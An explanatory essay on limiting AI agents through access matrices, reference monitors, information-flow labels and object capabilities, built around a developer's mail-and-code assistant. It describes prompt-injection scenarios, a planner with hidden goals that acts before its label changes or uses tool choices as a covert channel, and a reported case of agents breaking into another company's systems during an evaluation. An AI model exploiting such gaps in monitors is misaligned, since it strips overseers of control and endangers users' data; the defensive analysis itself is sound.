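# Separating what an AI agent may perceive from what it may change

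## What it means to let an agent read but not change things

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it observe and alter things outside itself. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system for policing such agents. They divide the tools into functions that gather information, such as reading an email, and functions that cause side effects, such as making a bank transfer. Whoever sets up an agent can grant the two separately. *Read permission* covers what the agent may observe, and *change permission* covers what it may alter. Sending data or messages to anyone else requires change permission, because a sent email changes somebody else's mailbox and can't be reliably recalled.

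The distinction between permission to read and permission to write is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used it to illustrate the word "permission". Agents are new in that nobody fixed their actions in advance and nobody can check their goals with much confidence. If an agent's permissions are tight enough, perhaps its goals matter less. How much less depends on what the permissions cover and how reliably the software enforces them.

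### Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice, a software developer, has an assistant that reads her mail and her team's code repository. Its tools would also let it send mail in her name and merge code, which means adding a proposed change to the version everyone on the team uses. The classic way to write down who may do what is an access matrix. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave it a row for each domain (roughly, each user or program with its own set of powers), a column for each object that needs protecting, and entries such as "read" and "write". Here is one for Alice, with two possible rows for the assistant:

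| | Alice's stored mail | Outgoing mail | Code repository | This matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, change | change | read, change | read, change |
| Assistant with full access | read | change | read, change | |
| Assistant that only reads | read | | read | |

An empty cell means access is denied. Saltzer and Schroeder call this fail-safe defaults, and they favor it because mistakes are easier to notice. When a system grants access explicitly, a mistake usually leads to a refusal, and the user complains. A mistake in a list of what to forbid allows unintended access, which can go unnoticed for years.

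The last column looks fussy but it matters. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can get at file X, Saltzer and Schroeder point out, it isn't enough to look up O'Hara's entry for X. One also has to check whether O'Hara may change that entry, and then whether O'Hara may change who may change it. An assistant that could edit its own row would in effect hold every permission in the table. (A system can also store each row with the program it belongs to, as a list of unforgeable references called capabilities.)

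The columns name resources rather than tools. *AC4A* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents can access, also applies its permissions to resources, so one rule covers both an agent that calls an API and an agent that clicks through web pages. A rule that forbade only the "send email" tool would not stop an assistant from opening Alice's webmail in a browser and sending an email there.

Companies are starting to write tables like this. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists 15 permissions for agents at a model company and splits reading from writing wherever the security implications differ. Reading email and sending it outside the company are separate permissions, as are reading code and opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The company's policy never lets an agent write to a database, so the only database permission is for reading. According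 to the paper, the main risk of reading is leaks, while writing risks lasting alterations and impersonation.

An assistant in the bottom row of Alice's table can read a confidential contract but has nowhere obvious to send it. To leak the contract, it also needs a way to send it out, which means a change permission or something that works like one. The danger therefore often comes from a read permission combined with a change permission, so some defences label data and make the permission to send depend on what the agent has already read.

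### Broad and narrow

Permissions come in degrees, but a rough cut into broad and narrow is enough to tell four sorts of agent apart.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its coding agent, Claude Code, could read freely at launch but needed the user's approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. The bottom row of Alice's table is a stricter version of the same idea.

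When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, it can read and change very little. The code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files and no workspace that outlasts the session. Anthropic describes the blast radius, meaning the most damage a failure could do, as minimal, and says that what Claude can accomplish there is just as limited.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by contrast has broad access both to read and to change things. Tiffany and colleagues class it as a general-purpose agent, the kind that developers give a wide set of tools because nobody knows in advance what the user will ask for. Companies are also increasingly giving agents broad access of both kinds internally. Anthropic reports that it would once have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such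 access was routine twelve months later.

A system can grant broad power to change things while allowing little reading. In Saltzer and Schroeder's opening example, an airline's reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for any passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but may not print the passenger list. Part of Sapien works similarly. Before the agent starts work, a separate model writes the rules that will bind the agent for the whole task. This model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so that no other text can mislead it.

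Anthropic observes that a company can generally deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to the live system, which is the practical appeal of letting an agent read broadly but change little. The agent can still find things out, which is much of what people want from it, and a person makes the final change.

### What stands between the model and the mailbox

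The table needs a separate component to enforce it. Anderson (1972) described this component in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, and called it the *reference monitor*. It sits outside the program it checks and allows or refuses each action the program requests. In the example, when the model outputs a request to merge a change, the monitor checks the entry in the assistant's row and the repository's column, then either passes the request to the repository or returns a refusal.

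Anderson required any implementation of a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system met none of these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too big for a complete analysis, and several test break-ins had already succeeded against it.

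The requirement to check every request is usually called *complete mediation*, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. They meant it to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they distrusted reusing the results of earlier checks. If Alice withdraws the merge permission at noon, a monitor that relies on an approval stored that morning will keep allowing merges. Complete mediation is harder with agents than it was in 1975 because they often have several routes to the same result. Alice's assistant might merge code through the repository's interface, from a command line, or in a browser where Alice is logged in, and the monitor has to cover every route.

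The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the rule to hold. For Alice, this means the monitor, the matrix, the operating system underneath and whatever keeps her passwords away from the assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, deliberately excludes the model from this base and assumes nothing about its behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model would be a poor addition because an attacker can search for the 1% of forbidden requests that a 99% reliable monitor fails to deny.

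*Least privilege*, also from Saltzer and Schroeder's list, governs what goes into the table. Every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. The agent needs to reach issue 745 and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A phone app can ask for its permissions once, at installation, because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's proper row changes with each task. A person or a program has to work out the new row, often from a single vague sentence.

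A *sandbox* is a blunter control. NIST's *Sandbox* entry, in the US standards institute's glossary, describes a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from any system resource it isn't authorised to use. Alice's assistant might run the repository's tests in one, with a copy of the code and no network connection. Individual commands then need little checking, because the sandbox blocks most of the harm they could do.

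### Three ways to the same bad email

Now suppose that a confidential contract from Alice's mailbox turns up in a stranger's. At least three different stories could lie behind it.

The assistant may have fallen for a *prompt injection*, in which an outsider's message in the inbox contained instructions to forward the contract and the assistant followed them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that this attack ranks first in a well-known list of security risks for applications built on language models. The paper finds the usual description, "instructions hidden in data", too narrow. Detectors did about as well as chance when the attack misled the agent about the situation instead of using the telltale phrases. The harmful message might look like a normal request from Alice's accountant.

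The assistant may also have made an honest mistake. Alice asked it to send the contract to Bob, and it picked the wrong Bob. Mistakes can also be more elaborate. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that, with no attacker involved, ran into a "not found" result during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

Or training had unintentionally given the model a bad goal of its own, and getting the contract out served that goal.

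*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) names the same three possibilities. Anthropic instead uses the categories of misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and outside attackers, so mistakes and bad goals fall into one category. There is a case for grouping them, because the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing tasks in an internal evaluation, with no outsider directing them. It is debatable whether they had a bad goal or interpreted an ordinary one far too eagerly.

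The monitor can decide whether to allow a request without using the reason behind it. It allows agent $i$ to perform operation $x$ on resource $j$ exactly when $x \in A_{i,j}$, where $A_{i,j}$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix. If an assistant's cell for outgoing mail is empty, the monitor refuses its request to email a file, whether the assistant is hijacked, confused or ill-intentioned. Anthropic makes the same point about sandboxes, noting that a password that never enters a sandbox cannot leak from it, regardless of who or what tries to get it out.

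Safeguards inside the model instead act on what the model is inclined to do, and each cause of harm disturbs those inclinations differently. They have a poor record against determined attackers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

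Tiffany and colleagues tested rules enforced outside the model by assuming that the agent proposes whatever tool calls an attacker wants. They checked whether the policies that Sapien generates for particular tasks would allow any sequence of calls that carries out an attack. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks and attacks, the policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks. On Toolathlon, another set of test tasks, they ruled out 62–85%. These figures apply even if an adversary has altered the model's weights, but they depend on the enforcing software working and on every tool call passing through it.

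Most of the remaining attacks use actions that the task itself requires. If Alice wants the contract sent to Bob, the assistant must be able to send mail, and a rule about recipients leaves the wording of the message to the model. No exact rule can determine whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and a vague request from the user produces a loose policy. A monitor also cannot make an agent do its job. If the assistant quietly leaves the important message out of Alice's morning summary, for any of the three reasons, it has not requested anything that the table forbids.

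AI control is the research field that aims to keep AI systems safe even if a model has bad goals and deliberately tries to subvert its safeguards. The cause of a harmful request matters here because different causes test the monitor very differently, even when the requests are identical. Anderson found that the controls on computers in 1972 were only good enough to contain accidents and errors, because their designers had never seriously imagined that a user would attack the system. An assistant that picks the wrong Bob will not look for a bug in the software that stops it, but one with a goal of its own and enough skill might. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base and requires every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use, as the core of an operating system must when it runs a hostile program.

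## Label rules: how what an agent has read limits what it may do

Alice's monitor checks each request separately, so it can't stop an assistant from leaking the contract in two permitted steps. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, found the same gap in the access controls of the time, which governed immediate access to objects but did not cover the paths created when a program uses several permissions in sequence. Her model separates the right to obtain information from the right to pass it on.

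*Information-flow control* enforces that separation by attaching a label to each piece of data. The label records who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. The system carries the labels over to anything that programs derive from the data, and checks them before allowing an action. What an agent may do, as listed in its row of the matrix, therefore changes as the agent reads.

### Secrets may only move up

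The oldest label rules formalise the way governments handle classified documents. Bell and LaPadula (1973) began developing the mathematical model now named after them in *Secure Computer Systems*. In the model, every file has a classification and every program has a clearance, both on the same scale (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret), and information must never move from a higher level to a lower one.

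The two rules of the model follow from a pessimistic assumption. Nobody can tell in general what a program does with the files it opens, so suppose that it copies everything it reads into everything it writes. Let $a \sqsubseteq b$ mean that information at level $a$ may flow to level $b$. Then every level $a$ that the program reads and every level $b$ that it writes must satisfy $a \sqsubseteq b$. The easy way to guarantee this is to give the program one level $p$ that sits in between:

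$$a \sqsubseteq p \ \text{ for everything it reads}, \qquad p \sqsubseteq b \ \text{ for everything it writes}.$$

The first condition is "no reading up" and the second is "no writing down". Together they imply $a \sqsubseteq p \sqsubseteq b$, as safety requires.

The ban on writing down stops a program with top-secret clearance from writing an unclassified memo, whatever its subject, because the monitor can't detect whether the memo quotes a top-secret file. Leaving out the ban is a serious mistake. From a published description of the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system, Denning noticed that a process with top-secret clearance could write into existing files of a lower class, and so could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one.

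Nothing in the derivation depends on what the program is trying to achieve, so it holds equally for an AI model with bad goals.

The two rules protect only secrecy, though. A program with the lowest clearance may overwrite a top-secret file, because writing upwards reveals nothing to anyone below. Some later versions of the model let programs write only at their own level, partly for this reason.

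### Trust may only move down

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the mid-1970s, applies the derivation above in reverse. Its levels rank how far people can rely on the data, and it is meant to keep unreliable material out of reliable files. Information may flow from trusted to untrusted but not back, so a program may not read anything less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted than itself.

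Under the strict version, an assistant that merges code may not open mail from strangers. That is safe, but it rules out most of what Alice wants an assistant to do.

### Combining two labels

A single scale of secrecy doesn't work for Alice's mailbox, because an email that only Alice and Bob may read is neither more nor less secret than one that only Alice and Carol may read. Denning therefore allowed any set of classes with a flow relation between them, and worked out what structure the relation must have to be consistent.

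The order that defines which classes of data may flow into which must be transitive. If a program may copy from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, refusing a direct copy from $a$ to $c$ achieves nothing. Data that a program derives from two sources, of classes $A$ and $B$, also needs a class. Both $A$ and $B$ must be able to flow into that class, or the inputs couldn't flow into their own result. The class should also be no stricter than necessary. If some class $C$ may receive data from both $A$ and $B$, it must be allowed to receive the combination, because a program could always copy both into $C$ and combine them there. Exactly one class meets both conditions, the least upper bound or *join*, written $A \sqcup B$. A finite set of classes with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest class is a *lattice*.

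Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts, an integrity mark $i$ (trusted or untrusted) and a set $R$ of authorised readers. The join is

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\ R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. The sets of readers intersect because anyone who sees the combination may learn something about both sources. Data may flow to a destination if the destination accepts its integrity mark and everyone who can read there is in $R$.

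Suppose Bob, who works for another company, mails Alice to ask for a change to the login code. The mail's label is (untrusted; Alice, Bob). Alice also keeps a private file listing security holes that nobody has fixed yet, with the label (trusted; Alice). The assistant reads both and drafts a plan. The plan's label is

$$(\text{untrusted};\ \{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}\} \cap \{\text{Alice}\}) = (\text{untrusted};\ \text{Alice}).$$

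Here is what the assistant may do at each stage if the monitor enforces both parts of the label. The whole team can read the team's repository, which accepts only trusted material.

| The assistant has read | Current label | Send to Alice | Send to Bob | Merge into the team's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | trusted; everyone | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Bob's mail | untrusted; Alice, Bob | allowed | allowed | refused |
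| Alice's file | trusted; Alice | allowed | refused | refused |
| Both | untrusted; Alice | allowed | refused | refused |

The refusals in the last column have different causes. After the agent reads Bob's mail, the material isn't trusted enough, and Alice's colleagues aren't allowed to read it. After it reads Alice's file, the material is trusted enough, and the merge is refused only because it could reveal the security holes to the team.

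The monitor blocks the plan from being sent to Bob even if nothing in it comes from the private file. Costa and colleagues label a model's reply with the join of the labels on everything in its input, because they can't trace precisely which parts the model used. They mention a less conservative method, by Siddiqui and others, that looks for the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those messages alone.

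### What the rules are supposed to achieve

Bell and LaPadula's rules describe a mechanism. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* compare treating such rules as a definition of security to defining secure encryption by presenting one algorithm and declaring it secure. It would be better to define "no information flows from here to there" first, and then check whether the rules guarantee it.

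Goguen and Meseguer supplied such a definition in 1982 and called it *noninterference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it for a machine that starts in a fixed state and receives a sequence of actions $\alpha$. Each action $a$ belongs to a domain $\mathrm{dom}(a)$, roughly a user or program, and a policy lists which domains may influence which. Write $\mathrm{do}(\alpha)$ for the state after the sequence, and $\mathrm{output}(s, a)$ for what the machine returns when someone performs $a$ in state $s$. Finally, $\mathrm{purge}(\alpha, v)$ is the sequence with every action deleted whose domain may not influence $v$. The system is secure if, for every $\alpha$ and $a$,

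$$\mathrm{output}(\mathrm{do}(\alpha),\, a) = \mathrm{output}(\mathrm{do}(\mathrm{purge}(\alpha, \mathrm{dom}(a))),\, a).$$

In words, everyone sees exactly what they would have seen if the people who may not influence them had done nothing.

For example, suppose the policy forbids Alice's edits to her private file from influencing Bob. Alice adds an entry to the file, the assistant reads the file and writes to Bob, and Bob opens his inbox. If his inbox would have differed in any way without Alice's edit, even in whether a message arrived, her edit has interfered with him.

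Rushby proves that no reading up and no writing down are enough for noninterference, provided the reference monitor ensures two things. What an action returns and any new value it stores may depend only on things its domain is allowed to read, and the action may change only things its domain is allowed to change. He also explains why the original model got a bad reputation despite this result. It never defined "observe" and "alter", so someone could perversely swap their meanings and still formally satisfy the rules. Two of its sample commands for changing the access tables also let information leak, because the model didn't count the tables themselves as objects to protect, which is the same problem as in the last column of Alice's matrix.

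The rules are stricter than they need to be. In an example from Purdue University, a user with low clearance copies one secret file onto another without seeing either. Bell–LaPadula generally forbids this, though it doesn't violate noninterference. But a monitor can't enforce noninterference itself, because the definition compares two runs and the monitor observes only one. It has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check as events happen.

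Agents rarely get the full guarantee, because information can flow through a decision as well as through a copy. Denning called flow through a decision an implicit flow. If a program sets $b$ to zero only when $a$ is zero, someone who later looks at $b$ can learn about $a$, even if the program never executed the assignment. Similarly, Alice's assistant might send Bob a harmless "see you tomorrow" only when the login hole is on her list. According to Costa and colleagues, once an agent has called any tool that may read a secret, full noninterference would essentially mean refusing every call with effects an outsider can observe. They settle for a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer infers from the agent's choice of tools. A planner (the part of the system that decides which tool to call next) could deliberately use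 its choices as a code, which would be one kind of covert channel.

### Reading that costs change permissions

Biba's strict rule bars a trusted assistant from reading untrusted mail. The *low-water-mark* rule lets the assistant read the mail but then lowers its level to untrusted, so it can no longer write to trusted places. The corresponding rule for secrecy is called the high-water mark, because reading secret material raises the level.

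In the lattice these are the same rule. If the agent's current label is $\ell$ and it reads an item $x$, its new label is $\ell \sqcup \ell(x)$. It may write to a destination $d$ only if $\ell \sqsubseteq \ell(d)$. Since $\ell$ never decreases, the set of permitted destinations can only shrink. Some systems that Denning reviewed already gave each process a class that never decreased. LOMAC, from 2000, applied the low-water mark to integrity in ordinary operating systems. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) names LOMAC as a forerunner of its own system, which enforces label rules on the commands an agent runs.

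The low-water mark suits an agent better than a fixed level, because nobody has to decide in advance what the agent will need to read. The trouble is that reading is most of what an agent does, and the labels pile up. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has an example that needs only two emails. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet. After reading both, the agent has the label

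$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\},$$

and can't answer Marco without asking. It can't answer Priya either. By the end of a full inbox, Alex is likely to be the only person the agent may write to.

Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters on 17 office and coding tasks, some of which required untrusted data, some confidential data, and some both. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent finished all 24 runs of tasks that didn't require both, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. When a simulated user approved every harmless request, the agent finished 21 of those 27, with about two and a half requests per completed task. An office assistant ordinarily needs both kinds of data, because it reads outsiders' messages alongside its employer's documents.

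Some restrictions accumulate only because tracking is coarse. Flowsh counts a file as read as soon as a command opens it, and gives everything from one web address the same label, so it treats all of GitHub as a single source. If a command reads a secret only at the end, the files it wrote earlier are still marked secret. Finer tracking would help, but it requires analysing or modifying every program the agent runs. Starting a new conversation resets the agent's own label, but files keep theirs, so reading an old file brings the old restrictions back.

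### Declassification and endorsement

Almost every useful system needs some flows that the plain rules forbid. A login program must tell a stranger whether the password was right, and each answer reveals a little about the password. *Declassification* is an authorised decision to let secret data out, and *endorsement* is an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. Alice declassifies part of her private list when she tells Bob about the login hole, and endorses Bob's mail when she tells the assistant to carry out his request.

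Rushby shows why such exceptions don't fit into a system of levels. In his example, information may go from top secret to confidential through a component called the Downgrader, but never directly. Any policy in which permission to influence is transitive amounts to a system of levels, and this one is intransitive. The definition of noninterference therefore has to change so that the purge keeps an action if a permitted go-between acted after it. The new definition guarantees only that the information passes through the Downgrader, which must itself be trusted to release the right things.

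For agents, the Downgrader is usually a person answering a prompt. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a harmless but untrusted email listing ten tasks, each of which needs a protected tool. The user must approve all ten calls separately unless the system supports endorsement, which lets the user approve the email once and the agent do the rest alone. However, a user who endorses an email without noticing a malicious task in it has approved that task too. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their system because whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation, and approving individual calls accounts for this better than a blanket release.

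Endorsement can also be partial. Costa and colleagues let a second model, which has no tools, read the untrusted text and answer in a fixed format. If the format is yes or no, the outsider who wrote the text controls at most one bit of what the planner sees, and a policy may accept that much influence. The limit applies to each answer, so twenty yes-or-no answers would let the outsider choose among about a million combinations.

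### Two rules for agents

Kolluri and colleagues reduce all this to two rules, which they say are enough for most practical cases:

- *Trusted action* allows a call if the planner decided on it in a trusted context, meaning that nothing untrusted had entered the model's input by then.
- *Permitted flow* allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data.

The trusted action rule comes from Biba's model, and the permitted flow rule from Bell and LaPadula's. The trusted action rule needn't apply to every part of a call. For a tool that sends a message, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted context for the decision to send and the choice of recipient, while letting the text draw on an untrusted web page.

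A tool that sends data out could fall under either rule or both, and how a system combines them matters. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for tools with serious effects, but accept either trusted action or permitted flow for tools that send data out. They do this for convenience while keeping some security. Alice must be able to tell her assistant to send a private document to somebody new, and the system should do so as long as no outsider could have planted the instruction. Allowing a release on this condition is called *robust declassification*.

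### A hostile mail and a hostile planner

Suppose someone takes over Bob's account and sends Alice an email with hidden instructions for her assistant to send Bob her list of security holes and delete the login code. The assistant reads the email, then the list, and tries to obey. Its context is now untrusted, so the trusted action rule blocks both the message and the deletion. The permitted flow rule blocks the message because Bob isn't a reader of the list, but it doesn't block the deletion because that sends nothing to anyone. Costa and colleagues note that permitted flow alone doesn't prevent a prompt injection but does limit its effect.

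Suppose instead that there is no hostile mail and the planner itself has bad goals. Alice asks it to tidy up her list. It has read her request and her own file, both trusted, and decides to send the list to Bob and delete the login code. Trusted action allows both, because it works by tracing bad decisions to untrusted inputs, and here every input was trusted. Permitted flow still blocks the message, because it depends on the data and the recipient, and the argument for it already covers a program that leaks whatever it can.

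That protection disappears if a trusted context is enough by itself to permit a release. Costa and colleagues defend the exception by saying that a release in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". That is reasonable if the planner does what Alice wants, because without outside influence the intention was hers. But if the planner has goals of its own, the intention may be the planner's. A sample policy that Microsoft published for posting to a Teams channel has the same weakness. It allows the post if the context is trusted, and compares the channel's members with the authorised readers only if it isn't.

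The four possible arrangements compare as follows. "Leak" means sending data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, and "destroy" means deleting or damaging something without sending any data.

| Rules in force | Hostile mail: leak | Hostile mail: destroy | Bad planner: leak | Bad planner: destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted action only | stopped | stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
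| Permitted flow only | stopped | not stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| Either one for sending, trusted action for other changes | stopped | stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| Both for sending, trusted action for other changes | stopped | stopped | stopped | not stopped |

Kolluri and colleagues use the rule in the third row, which suits their purpose of stopping prompt injection. They explicitly assume that the planner is trustworthy. Against a bad planner, the rule does no better than trusted action alone.

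The two rules handle most honest mistakes the same way they handle bad goals. If the assistant picks the wrong Bob in a trusted context, the trusted action rule lets the message go and the permitted flow rule stops it, unless the wrong Bob is an authorised reader. Alex's agent would have sent Marco the sales figures with no attacker involved.

Kim and colleagues discuss moving from the third row towards the fourth. Their usual settings allow data to be sent to any recipient when the context is trusted. Removing that exception lets the system catch leaks that originate in the model itself, such as those from mistakes, backdoors or attempts to game a task, but they expect it to produce more requests for approval. In their tests, the agent completed all 15 runs that used confidential data and no untrusted data without requesting approval. This is convenient, but it means nobody is checking the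 agent's actions if the planner turns out not to be trustworthy. Removing the exception does not prevent destructive actions, because their example settings still allow writes to protected files in a trusted context.

Their tests also included an adversary that dictated everything the model produced once hostile text reached its input. None of 40 attacks succeeded when the system blocked every action it couldn't show to be safe. This doesn't show that the system would stop a planner with bad goals, because the tested adversary takes over only when untrusted text arrives, which is when the label changes and the restrictions begin. A planner with bad goals is hostile from its first step, while its context is still clean, so it can delete the login code before opening the mail. Kolluri and colleagues tell their planner its current label and the rules for each tool so that it can avoid needless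 refusals. A dishonest planner could use the same information to work out which actions to take before reading anything.

Could one repair trusted action by no longer trusting the planner? The label that Costa and colleagues give to a model's reply joins the labels of the conversation and the tool descriptions. The model itself contributes nothing, because they assume it is trusted. Without that assumption, the natural correction is to add a term for the model:

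$$\ell_{\text{reply}} = \ell_{\text{conversation}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{tools}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{model}}, \qquad \text{with } \ell_{\text{model}} \text{ untrusted}.$$

Every decision is then untrusted from the start, so the trusted action rule blocks every call it governs. A person or another trusted component must endorse any change to the login code before it is made. The assistant is back in the bottom row of Alice's matrix, where it can read the repository but someone else has to merge changes.

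Label rules protect secrecy better than integrity. Permitted flow doesn't depend on the planner's intentions, so an untrusted planner can still read Alice's private list and discuss it with her. It could mislead her about what the list contains, though, and anything it remembers from training has no label. There is no similar arrangement for integrity, because the monitor can use the rules to check whether an outsider might have influenced a deletion, but not whether the deletion is a good idea.

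## Object capabilities: whether read-only access can be kept read-only

If a monitor can't distinguish good deletions from bad ones, the safe course is never to let an untrusted assistant delete anything. In the access matrix, this means leaving the cell for that permission empty. But the assistant still needs to read, and some of what it reads may let it change something, such as a link that lets anyone who has it edit a document. Whether read-only access stays read-only depends on how the system represents permissions, which operating-system designers debated long before AI agents existed.

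### Access lists and capabilities

A system can store the access matrix by column or by row. If it stores columns, each resource has an *access control list* of the users who may use it. A program asks for a file by name, and the system looks for the program's user on that file's list. If it stores rows, each program has a list of *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives the right to use it.

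Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would run many people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter on the first such systems, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each running program. Each entry pointed to one object and stated the permitted operations, such as "read" or "read and write". To use an object, the program gave the position of its entry in the list, so it could not request an object that wasn't on the list.

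Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities are equivalent ways of storing a table of permissions only if the table never changes. With access lists, whoever owns a resource edits its list, and the list needs stable names for everyone who might appear on it. In practice those names are user accounts, so every program that Alice starts runs with all of her permissions. With capabilities, a program that starts another one passes it particular references, so Alice could start two assistants a second apart and give them entirely different permissions. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two approaches are fundamentally different in a formal model of programs.

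### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also collected statistics in a file called STAT in SYSX, so the company gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

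The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user once gave BILL as the name of the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

Every component worked as designed. Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply.

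The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate reasons to use files there, and it can't keep a list of sensitive files, because new ones keep appearing. Tymshare added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

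Capabilities remove the problem by combining a file's name and the permission to use it in a single reference. The compiler holds a reference to STAT and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes a reference to a file along with the request, and the compiler writes through that reference. The user has no reference to BILL, so they can't pass one even if they know the file's name.

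Alice's assistant can be confused in the same way. Suppose it may change any file in the repository, and Bob emails a request to save his notes under the name of the file that holds the login code. Bob can't write to the repository, but if the assistant looks up that name using Alice's permissions, it will replace the login code. Miller and colleagues call such permissions *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. If Alice's request to file the notes had instead come with a single reference, to a new file in her notes folder, the name in Bob's email would have been only text, and the assistant couldn't have used it to reach the login code.

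The fix works less well for a language model than for a compiler. Miller and colleagues point out that a deputy with several references must still keep track of what each one is for, and that one that tries every reference for every purpose can be confused even without ambient authority. The compiler's programmer could decide once to send statistics through one reference and debugging output through another. A model chooses afresh each time, from a context that may include Bob's mail. If it holds references to both the notes folder and the login code, the mail may cause it to use the wrong one. The remedy is to give the model very few references for each task, or to have ordinary code outside the model choose which one to use. A planner with bad goals will deliberately misuse any reference it holds, so the only protection is to withhold references.

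### Passing on less

*Attenuation* means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. A capability can be written as $(o, R)$, where $o$ is an object and $R$ is the set of operations it permits. The holder may pass on $(o, R')$ for any $R' \subseteq R$, but can't create a stronger capability. Some processors now enforce this. *Cerise*, a work on verifying programs for such machines, uses the name *capability monotonicity* for the guarantee that no program can gain authority by forging capabilities.

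Suppose the assistant passes the testing to a helper agent. An assistant that can read and change the repository can give the helper a read-only reference. An assistant that can only read can't create a helper that merges code, whatever Bob's mail persuades it to try. For longer chains, Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines the effective authority of the last agent as the intersection of everything granted along the way,

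$$E = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n,$$

leaving out any grant that has expired. An attacker who takes over the last agent gets at most $E$. Tallam argues for this bound from the structure of the system without proving it formally, and reports that a trial implementation obeyed it every time.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) applies the idea to booking a holiday. A traveller gives a coordinating agent a signed token with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token that only permits holding seats, up to $1,500. Before holding a seat, the airline can check that each token in the chain grants no more authority than the one before it. The agents' private keys stay in a separate module that signs for them, so text in a model's context can't cause the model to reveal the keys.

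Comparing two tokens is sometimes harder than comparing two sets. For example, it isn't obvious whether permission to hold seats on ten flights is weaker than permission to buy one. Subramanian and Sengupta say the answer depends on the domain, so somebody has to write the comparison for each service, and that code becomes part of the trusted computing base. The flight agent can also hold the wrong seats while staying within its limit.

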